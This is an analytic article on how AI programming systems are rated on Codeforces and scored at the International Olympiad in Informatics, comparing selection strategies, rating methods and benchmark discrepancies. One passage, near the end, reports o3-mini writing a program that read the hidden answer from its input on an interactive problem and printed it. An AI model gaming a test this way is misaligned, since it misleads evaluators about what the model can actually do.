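In the pair-sum problem, for example, the slow program gets full marks on the subtask limited to 2,000 numbers. Its outputs on that subtask's test inputs are therefore almost certainly right, and any correct solution to the full problem should produce the same ones. The system can discard every candidate whose outputs differ, without using a submission. The slow program itself would pass this check, so the system must rely on the scores or on another submission to rule it out.

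### The 2024 olympiad

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad with the IOI committee's permission, and a member of the IOI's technical committee ran a portal for its submissions. The system had the same ten hours and submission limit as the human contestants, but not the same hardware. It wrote at least 60,000 programs in that time, and OpenAI hasn't said how much computing power that took.

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 at the 2024 IOI, in the 49th percentile. Since about half of IOI contestants receive a medal, this was close to the boundary for bronze. The same system, with its full selection strategy, was in the 98th percentile on Codeforces. The two results are compatible because each country sends only a few students to the IOI, while anyone can open a Codeforces account.

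OpenAI also calculated that picking the 50 submissions at random would have given an average score of 156. Its selection strategy therefore added 57 points without changing the programs.

A third score shows how much the strategy missed. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection at all, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. OpenAI checked these programs afterwards on a copy of the contest. No human contestant could have submitted so many, so this isn't a gold-medal performance, but it does show what the model was able to write. Of the roughly 206 points between random selection and submitting everything, the strategy captured a little over a quarter. (The comparison is approximate, because the paper is unclear about whether the two pools of programs were the same size.)

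Even with 10,000 submissions, the results were uneven:

| Problem | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nile | 100 |
| Message | 79.64 |
| Sphinx | 71.5 |
| Hieroglyphs | 44 |
| Mosaic | 37 |
| Tree | 30 |

Only Nile received full marks, all from a single program. On several other problems, the score combined results from two programs. For Sphinx, one program got half credit on every subtask, for 50 points, and another got full credit on the first three subtasks, worth 43 points. Taking the better result on each subtask gives 43 points plus half of the remaining 57, or 71.5. A Codeforces user noted that the 44 points for Hieroglyphs would have placed fourth among the contestants on that problem.

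With so many submissions, a wrong program might also pass the official tests by luck. One Codeforces user suspected that the solution to Message had done this, but after a second look accepted that its approach was sound.

Extra submissions raised the score by almost 150 points, from 213 to 362.14. One Codeforces user had expected them to hardly help, because careful testing against simple, slow programs would be nearly as good as the official verdict. That was too optimistic for the selection strategy OpenAI used. On a hard subtask, perhaps only a handful of 10,000 programs are correct. Clustering can separate them from the rest, but the system must then identify the right small cluster without correct outputs to compare it with. Within the submission limit, the result therefore depends on how well the system scores the candidates.

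Saengja also concludes from the 10,000-submission result that the model could already produce the solutions but rarely did. If so, more reinforcement learning could make those solutions come up more often and reduce the need for an elaborate search. o3's later result on the same six problems fits this view, since o3 passed the gold threshold with 50 submissions per problem and a much simpler way of choosing them.

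## o3 and its rating of 2724

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1. During the livestream, Willison (2024) recorded a Codeforces rating of 2727 for o3 in *Live blog*. Two months later, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gave the rating as 2724 and did not explain the difference. A rating of 2724 puts o3 in the 99.8th percentile and, by OpenAI's estimate, among the top 200 active contestants in the world.

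o3 is a general reasoning model like o1, but OpenAI trained it for much longer. In its launch post for the finished model, OpenAI (2025) says it had increased the computing power for both reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning by another factor of ten. The rating of 2724 is 510 points above that of o1-ioi with its hand-built selection strategy, which implies odds of about 19 to 1 that o3 finishes higher. An appendix to the paper explains the calculation and breaks the results down by problem, so it is possible to see what the rating rests on.

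### Twelve contests

OpenAI used 12 Codeforces contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024. Four were for Division 1 only and eight were also open to weaker contestants. Together they had 102 problems, rated from 800 to 3500.

All 12 contests took place after the cut-off date for o3's training data. OpenAI also searched the training data for text similar to the test problems and found none. The problems were therefore new to o3, as they had been to the human contestants.

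OpenAI originally measured progress on a set of mostly Division 2 problems, and built this harder set when o3 did very well on the first one.

OpenAI left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade, which probably raised o3's rating a little. In an interactive problem, the program exchanges messages with the judge, for example to find a hidden number by asking questions about it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini dropped to a rating of around 1500 on interactive problems, far below its overall level. If o3 had the same weakness, including the contest would have lowered its rating, but not by much, since it was only one contest in thirteen.

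### Attempts and solving times

o3 could make ten submissions per problem, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the full set of tests. To make sure that its own judge was as strict as the real one, OpenAI also submitted solutions to the hardest problems on Codeforces itself.

This rule favours o3 in one respect. A person whose wrong program passes the pretests will usually move on to the next problem and lose the points after the round, whereas o3 submitted another program for the same problem. The advantage was small, because Division 1 pretests are usually strong and about 85% of the problems o3 solved took only one submission.

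In another respect the rule favours the humans. o3's ten submissions were independent of each other, so it couldn't use a failed attempt to repair its program, as a person can.

OpenAI's treatment of time also favours the humans. It gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. A model can work on every problem at once, and on a large enough cluster it would finish many of them within minutes, so o3's rating would have been higher than 2724 with its real thinking time and unlimited hardware. On easy problems in the combined rounds, the median solver is also much weaker, and presumably slower, than a person rated 2724.

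This choice addresses an objection that raoxj, a Codeforces user, raised in December, before OpenAI published its method. raoxj worked out which problems a model would need to solve to perform at 2727 if it submitted each correct program within the first minute. In Codeforces Round 980, for instance, it would need 2,532 points, which it could get by solving every problem rated 1700 or below and having a 69% chance of solving the next one, rated 2400. raoxj concluded that the claimed rating might reflect the reasoning skill of someone rated 2200 or 2300 who types impossibly fast. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a speed bonus that OpenAI didn't give o3.

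### Fitting one rating to twelve results

OpenAI used the points for each problem to work out o3's total in each contest and the place it would have taken. It then estimated o3's rating by maximum likelihood, choosing the rating that made these 12 places most likely, given the ratings of the people in each contest.

For a single contest, let P_j(R) be the chance that a system rated R finishes above person j, according to the Elo formula. The quantity to maximise is

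log L(R) = Σ log P_j(R) + Σ log(1 − P_j(R))

where the first sum covers the people who finished below the system and the second covers those who finished above it. A higher R improves the first sum and worsens the second. The two effects balance when the number of people the system was expected to beat equals the number it actually beat, or in other words when its expected place equals its actual place. In the four-person example from the first section, the method would again give 2215 for second place.

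A single rating has to fit the results of all 12 contests as well as possible. OpenAI averaged across contests so that those with more entrants would not count for more. It also tested the method on human contestants and recovered their known ratings.

AlphaCode's rating came from replaying ten contests in order, which gave the last few the most weight. o3's rating doesn't depend on the order of contests and has no starting value. This slightly helps a strong system. A new account that starts at 1400, performs at 2724 in every contest, and keeps about three quarters of its old rating each time would still be about 40 points short after 12 contests.

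### Which problems o3 solved

o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, by a count of the paper's per-problem results. The table sorts the problems by rating. Its last column gives the number a person rated 2724 would be expected to solve under the Elo formula.

| Problem rating | Problems | Solved by o3 | Expected at 2724 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2000 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| 2000–2400 | 22 | 20 | 21 |
| 2500–2900 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
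| 3000 and above | 24 | 3 | 1 |

The fit is good, and o3 did better than expected where it deviated most. It solved 13 of the 18 problems rated between 2500 and 2900, so its rating does not come from easy points, as raoxj had suspected it might. It also solved three problems rated 3100, 3300 and 3400.

The failures are stranger than the totals suggest. Codeforces names a problem by its contest number and a letter, and o3 failed on 1943 B, which is rated 2000. A person rated 2724 would solve such a problem more than 98% of the time, yet only one of the 1,162 programs that o3 wrote for it was correct. On 1965 D, rated 2900, 690 of its programs were correct. (The other two failures below 2500 mean less. Both were the last problem of their round, where the hardest ones normally go, so their ratings of 1900 and 2000 are probably mistakes.)

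OpenAI also compared o3 with people who had entered at least eight of the 12 contests. The best of them solved over 85% of the problems, compared with about 72% for o3. The paper therefore overstates o3's ability when it concludes that models like o3 nearly match the best humans in the world. By the Elo formula, the odds that a person rated 3500 would finish above o3 are almost 90 to 1, and in the appendix OpenAI itself describes the very best humans as much stronger.

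### Ten programs out of 1,162

In its main text, OpenAI contrasts o3 with AlphaCode and o1-ioi, which depended on selection strategies that people had designed. o3's rating also involved selection. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, a learned scoring function ranked them, and the top ten became its submissions. OpenAI describes neither the function nor its training.

Problem 1919 E, rated 2600, shows how much the ranking could do. Only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one with a probability of

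1 − (1 − 6/1162)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one time in twenty. o3 solved the problem with its second submission, so the scoring function had placed one of the six correct programs second out of 1,162.

Ranking the programs was easier on 1951 F, rated 2500, because 53 of them were correct and random picks would have succeeded 37% of the time. The top-ranked program was correct.

The ranking could also miss correct programs. For problem 2002 F2, rated 2800, o3 wrote seven correct programs, one more than for 1919 E, but none ranked in the top ten.

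For 13 problems, o3 wrote between 1 and 14 correct programs. Choosing programs by the ranking solved seven of these problems, while choosing at random would have solved fewer than one on average. o3 solved every problem for which it wrote 25 or more correct programs, about 2% of the programs it wrote for each problem.

The same results show how many of the 102 problems other ways of choosing would have solved. The last column of this table gives the rating at which a person would be expected to solve that many.

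| Programs submitted | Problems solved | Matching rating |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 46 | about 2100 |
| The top-ranked one | 62 | about 2500 |
| Ten at random | 62 | about 2500 |
| The ten top-ranked | 73 | about 2800 |
| All 1,162 | 79 | about 3000 |

The matching ratings are crude, since they ignore solving times and penalties for failed attempts. For the method OpenAI used, the figure is roughly 100 points above the official 2724. The differences between the rows are more informative. Ranking the programs added roughly 300 points over ten random picks, and ranking plus the nine extra attempts added about 700 points over a single random program.

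OpenAI gives no rating for a single sample, which is what a user gets by asking the model once. The figure of about 2100 in the table is the nearest substitute. It isn't quite fair to o3, because human contestants also discard bad drafts before they submit, though they don't write a thousand of them.

Selection also affects comparisons between o3 and earlier systems. The 1,051-point gap between o1 and o3 reflects both a better model and the ranking of 1,162 programs, and OpenAI mentions no such ranking for o1. The 510-point gap between o3 and the complete o1-ioi system is a safer measure of how much the model improved, because both ratings include selection from a large pool of programs.

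o3 relied far less on selection than AlphaCode did. About 45% of the programs it wrote for this much harder set of problems were fully correct, whereas fewer than 1% of AlphaCode's passed even the example inputs. It also wrote only about a thousand programs per problem, while AlphaCode wrote up to a million.

### Checking a fast program against a slow one

Before giving its answer, o3 does some of the work that selection did for earlier systems. Like o1, it can write and run code while it reasons, and it runs its programs on the example inputs. When a correct answer is hard to recognise, it often writes two programs.

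o3 writes two programs, a fast one to submit and a brute-force one to check it. The brute-force program tries every possibility, so it is too slow to submit but simple enough to trust. o3 runs both on many small inputs and compares the outputs. If they differ, the fast program is almost certainly wrong, and o3 can look for the error.

In the pair-sum problem, the brute-force program adds up every pair of numbers. Suppose the fast program has a bug that lets it use the same number twice. For a target of 10 and the list 5, 8, it would print YES, because 5 and 5 make 10. The brute-force program would print NO, so comparing the two outputs reveals the bug on a list of just two numbers.

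OpenAI's paper reproduces one such check, for a problem involving strings of letters. The short test o3 wrote generates random strings of up to four letters, each a or b, and compares the main program's answer for each string with the brute-force program's. It ends by printing that the small random tests have passed.

Human contestants call this technique stress testing. Because the test inputs are small, it doesn't show whether the fast program is fast enough. It can also miss errors if o3 has misread the problem, since both programs may then give the same wrong answers.

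According to OpenAI, nobody programmed o3 to do this, and the behavior emerged from reinforcement learning. Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors*, reports a similar remark from Ananya Kumar, an OpenAI researcher, who said that the model "just organically learns to do these things". This is plausible because training that rewards correct programs will also reinforce whatever o3 did to find its errors, and the technique appears in plenty of human writing about contests.

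The paper doesn't measure how often o3 checks itself in this way or how many points this adds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) provides indirect evidence from two smaller models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI trained them with methods similar to o3's and rated them on Codeforces problems with and without a terminal for running code.

| Model and reasoning effort | Without terminal | With terminal | Difference |
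|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 1595 | 1653 | +58 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 2463 | 2622 | +159 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 1366 | 1251 | −115 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 2230 | 2516 | +286 |

At high effort, running code added between 159 and 286 points. At low effort, it helped the larger model a little and made the smaller one worse. Presumably a model has to reason long enough to write useful tests and act on the results. If o3 benefited to a similar degree, running code added somewhat less to its rating than the ranking did.

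### The 2024 olympiad, with hindsight

OpenAI also tested o3 on the six problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, on which o1-ioi had scored 213 points. With the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored 395.64, about 35 points above the gold threshold. This was also higher than the 362.14 points that o1-ioi would have scored with 10,000 submissions per problem.

o3 received each problem whole, without o1-ioi's division into subtasks, and wrote 1,024 programs for it. That makes 6,144 altogether, about a tenth of o1-ioi's total at most.

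The selection was also much simpler. OpenAI submitted the 50 programs on which o3 had spent the most test-time compute, in effect those with the longest chains of thought. It used no clustering and, as far as the paper describes, no scoring function. The rule worked very well, even though a model can also reason for a long time because it is stuck. This suggests that o3 used much of the extra time to check and repair its programs, although OpenAI tested no alternative that would confirm this.

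OpenAI ran this test retrospectively rather than entering the competition, and used a later version of o3 than the one behind the Codeforces rating. The later version had trained on more recent data, but the olympiad still took place after its training cut-off, and OpenAI searched the training data for the problems without finding them. The score therefore looks sound, but no single version of o3 has been shown to have both a rating of 2724 and an olympiad score of 395.64.

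### The released models

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, alongside a smaller and cheaper model called o4-mini. It had used reinforcement learning to train both models to decide when to use tools, such as running Python code. In a chart published later that year, OpenAI reported ratings of 2706 for o3 and 2719 for o4-mini, both with tools. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues trace the 2719 rating to the April launch post and say it was achieved with terminal access and several attempts per problem.

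The released o3 was rated within 18 points of the early checkpoint, a difference too small to matter. The result for o4-mini is more surprising because this small model had caught up with o3. Its predecessor, o3-mini, came out less than three months earlier, at the end of January, and had reached 2073 at its highest setting, though without tools.

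## How one model can receive several ratings

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and reported a Codeforces rating of 2029 for it. Four months later, the company published a rating of 1530 for the same version.

The lower figure comes from DeepSeek's results for an upgrade called R1-0528. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek boosts AI competition with R1 model upgrade* (2025) reports that DeepSeek put the upgrade online in May 2025 without an announcement or technical documentation. NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 0528* reproduces DeepSeek's table of results, which gives 1530 for the original model and 1930 for the upgrade in a row labelled "Codeforces-Div1".

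*When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues), which pointed out the discrepancy, describes the 1530 as a downward revision. But the label suggests that DeepSeek ran a different test, using only Division 1 contests. If the 2029 came from easier rounds, both figures could be correct. Comparing January's 2029 with May's 1930 would suggest that the upgrade made the model 99 points worse, although it gained 400 points on the same test, from 1530 to 1930.

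*LiveCodeBench Pro*, by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, gives R1 a third rating, 1442, which is 587 points below DeepSeek's first figure of 2029. By the Elo formula, a contestant with the higher rating would finish above one with the lower rating about 29 times in 30.

### Four methods

DeepMind got AlphaCode's rating by replaying 10 contests in order, as if the system had a real account. OpenAI fitted a single rating to o3's rankings in 12 contests. Two teams outside those companies have built tests that rate many models by the same method.

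*CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen group, tested 33 models on 54 contests held between May and November 2024. A bot submitted every program to Codeforces, so the models' programs faced the same hidden tests and ran on the same machines as those of the human contestants. This also let the team grade problems with more than one correct output, which made up about 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems and needed special checking programs that Codeforces doesn't publish.

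CodeElo allows eight attempts per problem. It assumes the model submits in the first minute, so the model loses no points for time, but failed attempts still count against it. CodeElo calculates a rating from the model's place in each of 54 contests and averages the ratings.

Averaging gives a steadier figure than replaying. Suppose the ratings from single contests scatter with variance σ². The average of k contests then has variance σ²/k, which keeps shrinking as k grows. An account that moves a quarter of the way towards each new result never settles down in this way. Its variance V satisfies

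V = (3/4)²·V + (1/4)²·σ²

which gives V = σ²/7. However many contests it replays, the final rating is about as noisy as a plain average over seven. (Quan and colleagues' appendix puts the variance of a replayed rating at σ² itself, but even their own assumption, that an account moves halfway each time, gives σ²/3.)

LiveCodeBench Pro uses only the problem ratings, not the human standings, and treats each problem as an opponent under the Elo formula. It finds the rating that best explains which problems the model solved and which it failed. It also assumes in advance that ratings follow a bell curve, which moves the result towards the middle of that curve and keeps it finite for a model that solves everything or nothing. Without this assumption, the best rating is the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number.

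When two models attempt the same problems, their ratings depend only on how many they solve. A model that solves the ten easiest gets the same rating as one that solves the ten hardest. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues write that their method gives more credit for harder problems, but this is true only when the models have attempted different sets of problems.

| Rating | Attempts per problem | Solving time | Conversion |
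|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 10 | Simulated | Replay of 10 contests |
| o3 | 10 | Median human score | One fit to 12 places |
| CodeElo | 8 | First minute | Average over 54 contests |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 1 | Ignored | Fit to problem ratings |

### The same results under two methods

A hypothetical round shows how much the choice of method can matter. It has six problems, rated 800, 1200, 1600, 2000, 2400 and 2800, and a system solves the three easiest on the first attempt.

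Under LiveCodeBench Pro's method, the system's rating is 1800. At that rating, its chances of solving the six problems are 0.997, 0.969, 0.760, 0.240, 0.031 and 0.003, which add up to 3.

CodeElo's method also needs human contestants. Suppose 1,000 people take part, 250 each rated 1400, 1600, 1800 and 2000. By the Elo formula, about 187 would solve at least four problems, 427 exactly three, and 386 fewer. The system solves three. Because CodeElo assumes that it submits in the first minute, it ranks ahead of all 427 people who also solved three, and comes 188th. An expected place of 188th corresponds to a rating of about 2040.

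The two methods therefore give ratings 240 points apart for identical results, and the whole gap comes from speed. If the system had been as slow as the median person among those 427, it would have placed about 401st and again been rated about 1800. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that unlimited typing speed adds 200 to 300 points, which agrees well with this example.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose the system had solved the third problem only on its eighth attempt. With a single attempt per problem, it would have solved two, and LiveCodeBench Pro's method would give it 1400. Under CodeElo's rules, the third problem still counts as solved. If the round adds ten penalty minutes for each failed attempt, the seven failures add 70 minutes. A person who needs 10, 25 and 50 minutes for the three problems has 85 penalty minutes, so the system could still finish around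 the middle of the 427, with a rating of about 1800.

Real models show the same kind of spread:

| Model | Developer's rating | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 668 | 592 |
| o1-mini | 1650 | 1578 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029, 1530 | – | 1442 |
| o3-mini | 2073 | – | 1777 |
| o4-mini | 2719 | – | 2116 |

The developer's figure is the highest in every row. Some of the gap reflects different settings and model versions. The 2073 for o3-mini is for its highest level of reasoning effort, and both outside teams tested a later version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI rated at 808. The two outside tests agree fairly well on the models they share. Their ratings differ by 76 points for GPT-4o and 93 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is rated slightly higher than GPT-4o in both.

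### Order, division and luck

In a study published in February 2026, Zheng, Dong and colleagues examined how much a rating can change when the model and the formula stay the same. They covered five models: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini.

The team collected 79 contests from February to September 2025. It judged the programs on its own computers, so it needed its own tests. A language model wrote difficult inputs for each problem, and the correct outputs came from the official solution. After dropping problems whose answers it couldn't check, the team had 37 complete contests with 260 problems and 13,691 tests. (The paper's breakdown by division adds up to only 35 contests, three of them in Division 1.) Each of the three main comparisons used just eight contests, two from each division.

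The team acknowledges that generated tests can accept wrong programs and so inflate the ratings. When DeepMind earlier checked AlphaCode's accepted programs by hand, it found that this problem can be serious. Wrongly accepted programs probably distort the absolute ratings more than they distort the differences between two runs of the same model.

The first comparison concerned the order of submissions. If a model writes several programs for a problem and one is correct, submitting that one first avoids every penalty, while submitting it last incurs them all. The largest difference between the two orders was 394 points, for Qwen3 in a single Division 2 round.

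The usual effect is smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was about 17 points with three programs per problem, the smallest number tested, and 70 with nine, the largest. A random order would give a rating between the extremes, so the error would be smaller still. But testing on more contests doesn't remove the error, because a rule that always puts failures first lowers the rating every time.

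The choice of division had the largest effect. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1122 points. But each average comes from two contests, and the two Division 2 results were 344 points apart.

Ratings from small samples are especially unreliable in Division 1 contests. In one, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings differed by 1,348 points. When a model can barely solve any of the problems, its rating depends almost entirely on whether it solves one.

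Division 4 has the opposite difficulty, because its easy problems do little to separate strong contestants. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 both averaged 1500.5 there, although Kimi K2 was more than 300 points ahead in Division 1. Both models probably solved the same number of problems without a failed attempt, which would give them the same places.

CodeElo provides a better test of whether division matters, because it has more contests:

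| Type of contest | Contests | o1-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | 8 | 1197 |
| Division 2 | 33 | 1541 |
| Division 3 | 10 | 1906 |
| Division 4 | 3 | 1792 |

The effect is about 700 points, which is less than 1,122 but still very large. If o1-mini had been tested only on combined rounds, its rating would have been 381 points below its overall figure of 1578. Quan and colleagues left out Division 1 because most models could not solve even its easiest problems.

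Speed explains only part of the pattern. A model that submits instantly gains most where many people solve the same problems, but ratings also vary by type of round on LiveCodeBench Pro, which doesn't take time into account. There, o4-mini's rating ranges from 1840 in combined rounds to 2235 in Educational Rounds, which feature textbook techniques, and DeepSeek-R1's ranges from 1055 to 1522. R1 does better on that test in Division 1 (1319) than in Division 2 (1191), so a change of division alone may not account for the fall from 2029 to 1530.

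The third comparison was between repeated runs. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 over the eight contests in its first run, 1503 in its second and 1483 in its third, a spread of 349 points. Kimi K2 had a spread of only 29.

Luck of this kind does average out. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings varied from contest to contest with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Taking 400 as typical, the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of contests:

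| Contests averaged | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 8 | 141 |
| 12 | 115 |
| 54 | 54 |

The last row matches Quan and colleagues' figure of around 50 for CodeElo. On 54 contests, MiniMax-M2's spread would shrink from 349 to about 130 points if its runs were equally erratic. The scatter may also be smaller for a strong model, because much of it comes from weak models that solve one problem or none.

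When the same team tests two models on the same few dozen contests, a gap of 300 points is very unlikely to be luck. Zheng, Dong and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that comparisons of ratings are meaningless without standardized reporting. Their warning is much fairer for ratings from different teams, because if one team tests on Division 3 and another on Division 1, using more contests doesn't make the ratings comparable.

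### o4-mini without a compiler

OpenAI rated o4-mini at 2719, which is 603 points above the model's 2116 rating in LiveCodeBench Pro. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, who include medallists from programming olympiads, published that test in June 2025 to find out whether models program at the level of elite humans. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces, university contests and olympiads as each was released, so that no solutions were online yet.

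LiveCodeBench Pro tested o4-mini at high reasoning effort, with one attempt per problem and without being able to run code. It solved 83.1% of problems rated up to 2000 and 53.5% of those rated between 2000 and 3000. None of the tested models, including o4-mini, solved any problem rated above 3000.

The 0% is expected from a rating of 2116, because a person with that rating would solve a problem rated 3000 about once in 160 tries. The early version of o3 had solved three problems in this range, but with tools and many more attempts.

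To explain the gap to 2719, the team gave o4-mini more attempts. At medium effort, its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. The team attributes most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to tools such as a terminal.

This probably overstates the benefit of tools, because the 2334 is for medium effort. With one attempt, high effort scored 323 points higher than medium, so if OpenAI ran o4-mini at high effort, that could account for much of the remainder. The team couldn't check this because each pass at high effort cost about $200 and it stopped at three attempts. A gain of a few hundred points from a terminal would be consistent with OpenAI's results for its gpt-oss models.

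Testing a model without a terminal also puts it at a disadvantage to human contestants, who can compile and test their code before they submit it. Without a terminal, o4-mini wrote unusually many programs that did not compile, perhaps because it had learned in training to rely on a compiler to catch errors. The resulting rating is some evidence of the model's unaided reasoning, but it's a poor estimate of how the model would place in a contest.

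To see why models fail, the medallists also compared 125 rejected submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the humans and 25 fewer in implementation logic. It also submitted 45 more programs that failed the examples printed with the problem, an error that running the code would have exposed.

A model's rating varied with the kind of problem. Models did well on problems that call for known techniques, such as standard data structures, or for long step-by-step derivations. They did worse when the solution depended on a single unexpected observation. Most models were rated below 1500 on game theory and greedy problems. A greedy algorithm makes the best-looking choice at each step, and the hard part is often seeing which choice is safe. o4-mini was rated above grandmaster level only in combinatorics, dynamic programming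 and problems involving segment trees, a data structure for answering questions about ranges of a list.

The team concludes from this that high ratings come more from precise implementation and tools than from superior reasoning. The comparison of errors supports this for o3-mini, but the claim is less convincing for models in general. Without tools, o4-mini solved more than half of the problems rated between 2000 and 3000, which few people can do. Extra attempts also helped most on several of the weak categories, including game theory and greedy problems. The team suspects lucky guesses, since a contestant can often solve such problems by guessing a pattern without proving it.

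Interactive problems produced the strangest failures. For one, o3-mini at high effort wrote a program that checked whether its input included the hidden answer, as it does when people test such a problem locally, and printed the answer if it was there.

Ratings also depended on when a contest took place. o4-mini's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 over a series of recent rounds, and the rating of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by nearly 600 points to about 1400. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters had begun to write tasks that are hard for AI systems, to discourage cheating, though they also allow that contest style may simply have changed. In either case, a model tested on newer contests could receive a lower rating than an equally good one tested a year earlier.

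### Two meanings of a percentile

Percentiles add another difficulty, because sources assign different percentiles to nearly identical ratings. OpenAI placed GPT-4o's rating of 808 in the 11th percentile. In a table that Quan and colleagues compiled for CodeElo from public Codeforces ratings in November 2024, 806 is in the 31st percentile. LiveCodeBench Pro gives a similar figure, placing a rating of 804 at about the 29th.

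| System and rating | Developer's percentile | CodeElo's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 392 | Below 5th | 11th |
| GPT-4o, 808 | 11th | 31st |
| AlphaCode, 1238 | 72nd | 61st |
| o1-preview, 1258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1, 1673 | 89th | 92nd |
| o1-ioi, 1807 | 93rd | 95th |

DeepMind reported that AlphaCode beat 72% of people, while OpenAI reported only 62% for o1-preview, even though o1-preview had the higher rating. The two companies used different comparison groups. DeepMind's group was people who had entered a contest in the six months before early 2022.

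The treatment of newcomers may explain the large disagreement near the bottom. In CodeElo's table, the lowest 13% of users have ratings between about 350 and 415, and many of them have probably entered only one or two contests. Codeforces displays a much lower rating for newcomers than the one it uses in its calculations. If OpenAI counted them at the higher rating or left them out, fewer people would fall below 808.

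The disagreement mostly fades at higher ratings, but percentiles near the top hardly change when the rating does. In CodeElo's table, the 98th percentile starts at 2019 and the 99th at 2157, so every rating from 2157 to about 4000 falls in the 99th percentile. The percentile alone therefore can't distinguish o4-mini's rating of 2719 from one 500 points lower.

### Contests that the models may already know

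A high rating can also come from old problems. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which several copies of a language model plan, write, test and try to break programs for contest problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all reached ratings between 2700 and 2850 without the system and at least 3000 with it.

The team used 12 contests, Codeforces rounds 952 to 963, and describes them as the first 12 with public editorials after the models' training cut-offs. This is very doubtful, because the contests seem to date from about two months in the summer of 2024. In *Thanks you for Codeforces Round 952 (Div.4)*, conqueror_of_timosh (2024) thanked the organisers of round 952 on 12 June 2024. In *Codeforces Round 964 (Div. 4)*, SlavicG (2024) announced the round after the last one in the set for 6 August 2024.

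Even some older models had later training cut-offs. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues list October 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from the same company as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is unlikely to have an earlier cut-off. The problems, with their official explanations and thousands of correct programs, had probably been online for many months when the developers gathered their training data. A model could then recall part of a solution instead of working it out.

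The description of the contests is also wrong about their divisions. Li, Tian and colleagues say they used Division 2 rounds and combined rounds for Divisions 1 and 2. But round 952 was for Division 4, and 74TrAkToR (2024), in *Codeforces Round 954 (Div. 3)*, invited people rated up to 1600 to round 954. The numbers 952 to 963 cover exactly 12 rounds, so both of these easier rounds seem to belong to the set.

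Easy rounds can badly distort this calculation. A system that finishes first has no finite rating, so the team's computer search would stop at its upper limit, which is 5000 in the paper's example. Suppose a model performed at 2300 in ten of twelve contests and won the two easiest. With each win entered as 5000, its average would be 2750, in the middle of the range for the three models without Solvita. The team may have handled wins differently, but the published procedure includes no safeguard against this.

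Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with ratings above 2700. On 165 problems from CodeContests, the collection DeepMind built for AlphaCode, the three models solved between 40% and 47% with one program per problem. AlphaCode had solved about a third of a similar set, even with ten submissions per problem. The 2026 models are surely much stronger than AlphaCode, but these 12 contests are poor evidence of how much stronger they are.

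## AI systems at the International Olympiad in Informatics, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI entered a system in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics in Sucre, Bolivia, while the contest was running and before any solutions had been published, so the system couldn't recall them. It scored 533.29 points out of 600, above the gold threshold of 438.30. Only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher, so it would have placed sixth. The best human contestant, Hengxi Liu, scored 591.23.

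According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*, the system kept to the contestants' limits of five hours per session and 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI said the system had no internet access. The company did not train any model specifically for the olympiad. It used several general reasoning models, the best of which had recently reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another model and a simple heuristic then chose which of their programs to submit.

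OpenAI has not said how many models it used, how many programs they wrote or how much computing power they needed. These omissions matter because writing more programs can raise a score considerably. OpenAI's entry from the year before, o1-ioi, wrote at least 60,000 programs.

### What the organisers could vouch for

The 2025 olympiad let AI companies take part on site or online, and OpenAI took part online. According to the organising committee's minutes (IOI, 2025), contest staff watched the on-site company, which could therefore announce that staff had verified that it had no internet access or meaningful human help. The committee described online participation as verified "only by the honour system". Online companies could say that they had followed the human time and submission limits, but they also had to say that nobody had verified or supervised them for human interaction.

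Every company needed the IOI's approval to publish a result, and had to wait until a week after the closing ceremony so that the students got the attention first. The organisers therefore presumably saw OpenAI's announcement before it was published. But their approval would have covered only the publication of the score, and they could not confirm that the system had worked alone.

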